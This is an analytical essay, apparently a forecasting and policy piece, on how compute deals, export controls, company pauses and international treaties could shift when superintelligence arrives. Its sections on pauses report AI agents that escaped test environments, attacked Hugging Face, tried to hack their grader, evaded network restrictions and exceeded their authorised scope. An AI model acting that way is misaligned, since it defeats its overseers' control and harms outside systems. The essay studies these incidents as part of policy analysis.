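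These sums mostly continue an existing trend, so they are less of a reason to change forecasts than their size suggests. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, 3.8 times as much as a year earlier. It owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is just under four times its annualised spending in the first half of 2026. The midpoints of the two periods are a year apart, so spending that amount would mean growing at about the same rate as the year before.

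The comparison is rough, because some of the obligations are not for computing and Anthropic will probably buy more than it has promised. But if a dollar also buys about 30% more computing power each year, the contracts imply that computing power will grow roughly fivefold a year, which compute-based forecasts already assume. Subtracting a few months from such a forecast because of these contracts would count them twice.

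Anthropic's existing contracts sustain that pace only briefly. It expects $451.6 billion of its obligations to come due before the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after the first twelve months, only 1.7 times the first year's figure. Anthropic typically buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the slowdown in contracted spending shows only that it has not yet signed the contracts needed to sustain the pace, not that growth will slow.

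### How much would have been built anyway

SpaceXAI's deal with Anthropic probably added few chips to the world's supply. It gives Anthropic the use of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI had already ranked in September as the largest AI data centre in operation. *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска будет обслуживать Anthropic* (2026) reports that the companies made and amended their agreements between May and October 2026, for full delivery by December, which is too little time for almost anyone to plan and build a giant data centre.

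Anthropic's purchase of gas generators looks similar. According to Pakistan Times' *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $3.4 Billion Deal to Secure Power* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of generators that a Texas supplier had placed about two years earlier and could not fully finance. Orders for gas turbines far exceed what factories can make in a year, so another buyer would probably have wanted the generators.

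The case that the Broadcom and Oracle contracts caused new construction is stronger. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Other companies borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay, then build. *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (UA.News, 2026) reports that, for one $63 billion purchase of Broadcom's chips, Broadcom agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic defaults. Without that guarantee, the lenders might not have financed the same equipment.

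But new equipment for Anthropic does not necessarily mean more equipment overall. Reuters cites a projection by Moody's that the six biggest American technology companies will spend around $1 trillion on AI in 2027. If chip factories are working at full capacity, many of the chips Anthropic ordered would otherwise have gone to those companies. Over five or ten years, long contracts encourage manufacturers to build more factories, for the reasons that *GATE* describes. So the contracts mostly affect who gets the chips if the date is 2027 or 2028, but they could also affect how many are made if it is in the 2030s.

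Moving chips from one company to another can still bring the date forward if they go to the company closest to automating AI research. The SpaceXAI deal will cost Anthropic $37.2 billion a year at full delivery, about twice its annual rate of spending on all computing in the first half of 2026. At least two-thirds of that earlier spending went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. This contract is therefore the most likely of these to have sped up the leading research, although SpaceXAI can end it within months.

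### How far a deal could move the date

No published estimate seems to isolate the effect of any partnership, contract or state programme on the date of superintelligence. The closest is by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, who project that slower growth in OpenAI's computing power would delay AI's ability to complete month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. Their estimate compares two growth rates sustained over years, whereas most deals give a company a one-off increase in computing power.

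If a deal permanently multiplies a company's effective compute by m, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the formula for compute-based forecasts implies that the company reaches any given level roughly ln(m)/ln(g) years sooner.

| Extra effective compute | Time saved at 10.7-fold growth a year | Time saved at 2.5-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Half a month | 1 month |
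| 50% | 2 months | 5 months |
| 100% | 3.5 months | 9 months |

A deal that doubles the leading company's computing power brings the date forward by only a few months if progress is fast, because the company would soon have reached that level anyway. This estimate leaves out the extra experiments the chips would allow. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the computing power for experiments makes progress 1.24 times as fast, which would shorten a two-year wait by less than five months.

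Long contracts may have a larger effect by making a deliberate slowdown more expensive. AIStockWire counts $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, including minimum payments that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it leaves the chips idle. Anthropic can also borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom towards its leases, and the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if it fails to meet certain revenue conditions.

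The invented forecaster in the first section moved her median from 2030 to mid-2032 because she saw a 30% chance of a five-year delay. If contracts like these cut that chance to 20%, her median would move about eight months earlier, to late 2031. At the recent rate of growth, a doubling of computing power would save less time than that.

They may not cut it by that much. Anthropic says its customers want more computing power than it can supply, so a company that stopped training new models could use the spare chips to sell more access to its existing models. The contracts make it much harder to stop selling AI than to stop training it.

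### Power and supply chains

Governments can help every developer at once, unlike a contract that moves chips from one developer to another. American regulators have begun to address the kind of problem that delayed Project Jupiter. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that on 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Any effect on the date of superintelligence depends on what the operators change and how soon.

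A government could go further and pool several companies' chips in one project, as China does in *AI 2027*. By the formula, combining the computing power of three equally equipped companies would save less than six months at the recent rate of growth. Merging the companies could easily take up much of that time.

The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 came out of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, which commits the ten signatories to protecting sensitive technologies and the ports, networks and energy systems that supply chains depend on. The signatories also plan working groups, and the five proposed so far cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, security hubs and resilience. The declaration contains no spending commitments, production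 targets or deadlines.

The declaration's most likely effect is to make disruptions to the chip supply rarer. Preventing an embargo or port attack that would have cut off chips for a year would keep superintelligence from being delayed, but in a year without such a crisis the declaration may change nothing. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, did not sign. The Netherlands, home of the company whose machines print the finest circuits, was expected to sign the following week along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). VOA reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about the declaration, said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI.

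### Export controls

The day after the signing, the US Commerce Department released a rule meant to slow AI development in China. Earlier controls had restricted shipments of advanced chips, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was among the top customers of Oracle's and Google's cloud services.

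The new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already abroad if a data centre starts using them this way.

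The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 750 chips would perform about 10^25 operations in a year, a fifth of *GATE*'s figure for the largest training run at the beginning of 2025. A Chinese company could rent up to the limit at each of several sites, but training one large model across them would be difficult. It could also use chips inside China, which the rule does not cover.

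The rule mostly spares American developers but is harder on some of America's partners. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates and immediate disruption for many chip designers based in Israel. Singapore, the Emirates and Israel had all just signed the San Francisco Declaration.

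The rule also repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost anywhere. The government had never enforced it, so the repeal probably does little to bring superintelligence forward.

If the controls work, they will delay when a Chinese company could build superintelligence. They might not delay the first superintelligence, since the companies with the earliest forecast dates are American. They could even bring it slightly closer, because some of the chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent will go to American companies. The controls would delay it only if a Chinese company would otherwise have built it first, or if American companies decided to slow down because their lead had grown.

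## Pauses and pacing agreed by AI companies

Several leaders of those American companies now agree that AI development should slow down, but they have not agreed on a speed. Some say they want to slow down as long as their rivals do too. A company that stops alone risks losing customers, investors and researchers to the companies that carry on, and an agreement could make those losses much smaller for each company.

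### The case for buying time together

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counts 1,224 signatures and notes that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one immediately. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* lists Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI among the signatories. It also quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

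Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by defecting, whatever the others do. The comparison holds only if a company would gain by racing on after its rivals had stopped. If its leaders believed that the winner would probably lose control of its AI, they would have no reason to race on and would mainly need proof that the others had stopped.

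On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the letter and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

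He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He hoped these steps would allow "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability.

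According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei favours checkpoints rather than a halt to training. A company whose model has reached a certain capability would have to show that the model is safe before going further. Companies would use the extra time to improve their monitoring, their tests and their understanding of what happens inside a model.

He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. By the same reasoning, a one-month pause would be more useful later than now, which seems to be a reason to wait.

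Christiano thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later, when stopping will matter more. If a company stops without having secured its models, a thief could take them and continue its work, and companies cannot keep to a limit that nobody knows how to measure. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, it will be too late to start building these safeguards then. An early slowdown uses up some of a company's lead, which it might need later, so Christiano's argument is strongest if the slowdown is short and companies use it to build the safeguards.

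### Who agreed, and to what

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies should pace the frontier and promised to admit outside evaluators too, but he did not promise any particular speed. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, but does not mention any commitment from him.

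Mark Zuckerberg declined. He told the companies to police themselves without forming a cartel, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety concerns. Donald Trump also rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

Only the first of the three steps produced firm promises, and only from Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei added some unilateral measures on 30 November, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. His answer would show whether competition is his main objection or whether he would want to continue development even without it.

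### Why one company's restraint may not move the date

Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader were three months ahead of its nearest rival and stopped for a year while the rival continued at the same speed, superintelligence would arrive only three months later than it otherwise would have. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so the leader would soon have faced competition.

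A company that stops would also find it hard to retain its staff and keep its methods private, because researchers who want to build the most capable models can leave for a company that is still building them. Amodei and his co-founders, for example, took their expertise to a new competitor when they left OpenAI to start Anthropic.

But the spread of methods can also make a slowdown more effective, because companies that are behind learn from the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese companies six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and research. If the American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. ChinaTalk expects that limits on American companies' computing power or use of AI in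 research would shrink the American lead but not eliminate it.

A slowdown helps most if all the leading American companies take part. One company slowing down alone would have less effect on the pace of a rival such as Google, which does its own frontier research.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, but no leading company announced that it was complying. Musk signed the letter and founded xAI the same year. The 2026 letter has many more signatories who build frontier models, but they asked for much less.

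OpenAI was more specific in its 2018 charter. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. By the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, at least one company may be about that close. OpenAI has not publicly offered to stop competing with Anthropic, and in September it unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. This does not clearly break the promise, because OpenAI decides which projects qualify and may think it is ahead.

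Anthropic used to promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) notes that OpenAI had added a similar exception in 2025, under which it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Both exceptions let a company drop its restraint when competition is closest, which is when restraint would put it at the greatest disadvantage.

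Anthropic delayed a training run later in 2026 despite having close rivals, so it was still willing to slow down after dropping the pledge. But the delay was short, and Anthropic could choose its length.

### Competition law

An agreement between companies might work better, but it could be illegal. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American courts could treat it as an agreement among competitors to restrict output, which the Sherman Act of 1890 generally forbids. If a court decided that the agreement only restricted output, the agreement would be automatically illegal, and the companies probably could not defend it by showing that it made AI safer. If the restriction were part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

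According to the law firm, a promise that "we will collectively slow capability development" is legally much riskier than a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own schedule. But the safer promise leaves out the part that would delay superintelligence. An existing law on joint research offers only partial protection, so companies would need the government's involvement and possibly a new exemption from Congress.

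Amodei's essay mentions government mediation and antitrust waivers for this reason. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also thinks companies should work on voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time. Antitrust law does not stop a company from slowing down independently or admitting its own evaluators. This is probably why the companies have mostly done things that require no agreement on speed.

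Holland & Knight also lists companies' duties to shareholders among the legal risks. Anthropic has had public shareholders since 19 November, and they may object to a long delay that lets a rival catch up.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies did stop some work in 2026. In the table, "training" includes both pretraining and the later reinforcement learning.

| Company and month | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
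|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Mythos Preview's hacking ability | General release of the model | About two months, until a model of the same class came out on 9 June |
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release, and the largest planned training run of this kind | Two weeks for most of it; the largest run stayed on hold until 28 August |
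| Anthropic, August | Its models' break-ins to real systems during tests | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | An agent evaded network restrictions on 20 September | Other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models | No confirmed end date |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The model's planned October release | OpenAI shelved the release |
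| Anthropic, November | No incident; the company wanted better security and alignment | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January |
| Anthropic, November | Inadequate detection of misuse | General release of new frontier models | Until detection improves |

The details of Anthropic's November measures come from a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The dates of OpenAI's August pause come from the company's own account, *Path to Astra*.

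OpenAI's September pause was the broadest, but its length is unclear. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the agent that evaded network restrictions, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

OpenAI's pause has probably ended, at least in part. By late November, thezvi reports, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, new versions of its leading models that would have been difficult to prepare without testing. But OpenAI could have trained them before the pause, and releasing them does not prove it has resumed all the work it stopped. If outsiders cannot tell when even a pause this broad has ended, rivals would have trouble relying on one as part of an agreement.

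The reason for Anthropic's delay is also hard to verify. Some critics said the company had missed its schedule and was presenting this as caution. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Anthropic's October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, which the company said was meant to protect its model weights from theft. The earlier disclosure makes it less likely that Amodei invented the explanation for his November essay, but it does not show that the company could otherwise have started on time.

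### Whether the pauses slowed anything down

No published measurement shows that any of these pauses slowed AI capabilities. Between August and October, Anthropic paused some of its training environments and Amodei called for a slowdown. METR studied the company during those months and found that progress had roughly doubled in speed. Its work ended before Anthropic's longest training pause would have begun in November, so it could not have measured that pause's effect.

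OpenAI stopped more work than Anthropic during those months. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. The pauses may not explain the difference, because they lasted weeks and the rate covers a much longer period. OpenAI's researchers may also get less help from AI.

The pauses were probably too short to detect. If a company's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 15 points a year, a complete two-week stop would reduce its gain by about 0.6 points, and a six-week stop by about 1.7. A single new model can easily raise the score by more than that. The companies also did not stop completely. While Anthropic delays pretraining, its researchers can keep improving algorithms and existing models, so its later models could be delayed by less than six weeks.

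Anthropic says it has also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and security, and that more than 100 others will follow. If they stay in those roles, the move could slow the company for longer than the training delay does. But it would have little effect on when superintelligence arrives if a rival built it first.

### Measures that limit speed and measures that reveal it

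Anthropic's clearest limit on speed is a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the model in research that makes future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day version hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that, once AI can improve itself without human help, reaching a critical level of capability takes six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total about one to one and a half years, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants.

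Even these totals are upper limits, because the previous model can keep doing research during each wait. They also depend on the number of generations, so a company could reduce the total delay by training fewer models with larger jumps between them, unless the rule prevented that.

Six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models as embedded evaluators since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. They can check whether the company observes the 14-day wait, but they cannot make it wait longer. Anthropic can also decide how much access they get, and thezvi reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators full "employee-like" access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

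METR depends on the AI companies' cooperation, whereas bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compares the evaluators, have legal authority. Some of METR's staff also have close social ties to people who work for the companies. One co-author of the November report on Anthropic's progress received and declined a job offer from the company during the project. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position would have to withdraw. Despite these weaknesses, evaluators could make an agreement on speed much easier to reach, because each company could learn whether the others were complying without seeing their secrets.

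On 29 September, Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord does not set a speed for AI development. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. If an auditor found that a company was moving recklessly, the company would decide what to do about it.

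In November, OpenAI proposed a way to measure the speed itself. It published figures on how its models' perplexity had improved during pretraining and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

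This could reveal an acceleration before a company had finished training or released the model. But the figures are comparable only if companies test their models on the same text and divide it into pieces in the same way. A company could also keep its model's perplexity steady and still make the model much more capable through reinforcement learning after pretraining. Publishing the figures would not slow anyone down unless companies or governments also agreed on a maximum rate of improvement.

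### AI Futures' plan for the US frontier

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in about a week and presented as tentative, contains the most detailed proposals for limiting the speed of AI development. Under these proposals, the US government would impose the limits, at first only on American companies. The simplest option is a temporary pause, during which a company could use its computing power only to serve customers. The company would have to stop training but could keep earning money.

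A longer-lasting rule would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. This would be a drastic change for a company like Anthropic, which has been spending most of its computing budget on its own work.

Companies could try to pass off capabilities research as safety research. To discourage this, the AI Futures Project would make them publish the code and results of their safety research, with some exceptions, so that rivals would benefit from any advance. The project still expects the safety research to help capabilities about as much as another 5% of computing power would. It also warns that too much openness could make the research less useful, because companies would avoid using their best algorithms in it.

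Another option would let companies use an AI model in AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, a wait about 20 times as long as Anthropic's. The rule would have the most effect when progress is fast, because a nine-month-old model would then be far worse than the newest one. Someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion is coming might accept the rule, expecting it to have little effect. Auditors would have to decide what counts as using AI in AI research, which could be difficult when programmers use the same tools for everything.

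The paper's preferred long-term system would limit risk instead of speed. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, perhaps 1% a month. In the paper's example, a full-speed takeoff lasts a year and a half and carries a 75% risk of an AI takeover, which the system reduces to about 40%. But three companies each running an independent 1% risk every month would reach a combined 40% in about 17 months, so the system would make the takeoff safer but not necessarily longer.

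Estimates of such a risk are very subjective, so a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. The paper acknowledges this and argues that rules on computing power would be harder to abuse because they would apply equally to every frontier company. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected more broadly to Amodei's plan, arguing that the largest companies would end up writing the rules and keeping smaller competitors out.

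Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They would wait until AI research crossed a danger threshold, then push companies to move resources from the riskiest work to safety or to wider use of existing AI. They say this will be impossible without preparation now, while the AI Futures Project thinks the government could begin pacing with almost no preparation. The two views are compatible, since a government can order a simple pause before it knows how to measure a threshold.

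### Laws that could delay training or release

The US government has already delayed some releases under existing powers. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. Neither delay necessarily slowed the companies' internal research. ChinaTalk makes the same point about longer release delays, but expects them to slow Chinese companies, which would have fewer new models to learn from.

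Amodei wants Congress to impose the 60-to-90-day wait and to let the government or licensed testers block unsafe releases. The wait would delay superintelligence more, because it would restrict what a company does with a model before anyone outside the company has used it.

Trump opposes binding rules and would probably veto a law like this. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. He thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate, but overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

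Wiblin thinks narrower measures with support from both parties have better prospects. One would require companies to protect their model weights from theft before training more powerful systems. It would delay only companies with inadequate security, and only until they fixed it. Anthropic has set aside at least six weeks for security and alignment work before its next training run, so the delay for a company in a similar position might be a month or two.

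## Agreements between states to delay superintelligence

A law that slowed every American company would still leave Chinese companies free to continue. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They think another country would catch up within a couple of years if the United States and China stopped together but let everyone else continue.

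In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed the Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. The statement is very short and doesn't specify how to measure consensus, which kinds of training the ban would cover, or who would enforce it. Three more detailed plans try to answer these questions in quite different ways.

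### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues have drafted the main articles of a treaty, with commentary on each. They define ASI as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that capability, so the treaty would instead limit the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run, which inspectors can count.

| Training run | Rule |
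|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

Scher and colleagues chose these low limits because nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous AI. The largest training run at the beginning of 2025 used about 50 times the maximum, based on *GATE*'s figure, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the maximum for its R1 model. Companies could keep running the models they already had.

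Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take 18 days to pass 10^22 FLOP, above which training requires approval, and about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where it is banned. A small group could therefore secretly do training that requires approval, but a banned run would take far too long.

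Limiting computing power would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would need permission to train it. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards ASI or makes violations harder to detect. It exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

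The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each had a veto. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips. If a country tried to build ASI anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project by other means. The restrictions would last until researchers had a record of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI reliably do what people intend. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

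The draft is a year old, and some of its assumptions are out of date. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to act before anyone trained an AI that could do much of AI research. After that point, governments would have to control how companies used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. If METR is right about Anthropic, that point is close or has already passed. A treaty signed now would probably need the more invasive controls that Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

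### Plan A

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, published a scenario in July in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They call it Plan A and present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Larsen told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that he wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* gives the sequence:

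| Year | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to stop developing new models for a time, but keep using existing ones |
| By 2030 | Most of the world's countries join a consortium that manages AI development |
| 2030–2035 | Companies develop more capable AI in stages, up to the level of top human experts |
| 2035–2039 | Capabilities stay at that level while researchers work on alignment |
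| From 2040 | Governments relax the limits, and companies build superintelligence |

The limit in the late 2030s would be roughly the TED-AI milestone. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that both countries would raise the permitted level at the same time and by the same amount. If alignment were still unsolved in 2040, the pause could continue.

Plan A would also require companies to publish almost everything about how they train AI, though customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo said on an 80,000 Hours podcast described by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that this would let outsiders see whether a company was taking risks, let the public learn what values it was giving its AI, and let companies in other countries catch up.

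MIRI's draft would do nearly the opposite by restricting the same research. In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter argued that AI advanced so quickly because of open publication, since Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their models. He expected researchers who could talk freely to find an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. One of the plan's authors replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter rules if governments would accept them. The reply is weak if researchers are close to finding such an algorithm, because nobody could withdraw it after publication.

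The most unusual part of the plan is a mutual threat to destroy computing power, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The world would keep building data centres during a ten-year delay, so if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power and go even faster than before. The plan would therefore enable the two countries to destroy data centres built after the deal, returning both to roughly where they began. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the plan would make the threat credible by putting Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia.

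### Deterrence by sabotage

The third plan doesn't need a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that states would sabotage a rival that tried to dominate the world with AI. The sabotage might start with covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. If every government expected this, none would gain by trying. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

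*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage could deter states from racing to build superintelligence. For this deterrence to be stable, states would have to tell each other what would provoke each kind of attack, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. Rivals would probably have to negotiate these measures, so the plan relies on diplomacy more than it first appears to. The paper also proposes tracking advanced chips to keep them away from terrorists.

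Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) doesn't set how long superintelligence would be delayed. Its threats of sabotage could hold superintelligence back for as long as they worked, or not at all if a government failed to notice a rival's progress in time. METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data and still needed about eleven weeks to estimate how much the company's research had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, and it would have to be confident enough in what it knew to start a conflict.

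VOA reports that Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November 2026 warning that people would struggle to control a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. If he is right, a state has reason to fear its own superintelligence as well as its rival's, but deterrence between states addresses only the rival's.

### What inspectors would have to detect

All three plans depend on governments knowing what their rivals are doing. Under a treaty, inspectors would have to check that companies had trained their declared models as they claimed and reported test results honestly. They would also have to make sure that nobody was using hidden data centres or many small groups of linked chips.

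Large clusters of chips are hard to hide because they fill big buildings and need a great deal of electricity and cooling. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the hardware for training frontier AI is much easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* uses satellite images and permits to estimate the power, computing capacity and cost of the largest sites. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, with the companies' announcements and found inconsistencies. Satellite images can therefore expose some false declarations without the owner's cooperation.

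Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory. They could use sales records to trace existing chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of these existing chips. It puts the initial cost of monitoring equipment in the single-digit billions of dollars, and expects monitoring to add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

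*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count chips and set up cameras that would show if anyone removed them. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would also have to distinguish training from ordinary use, and knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are computing. That distinction is getting harder to make because in reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does for customers.

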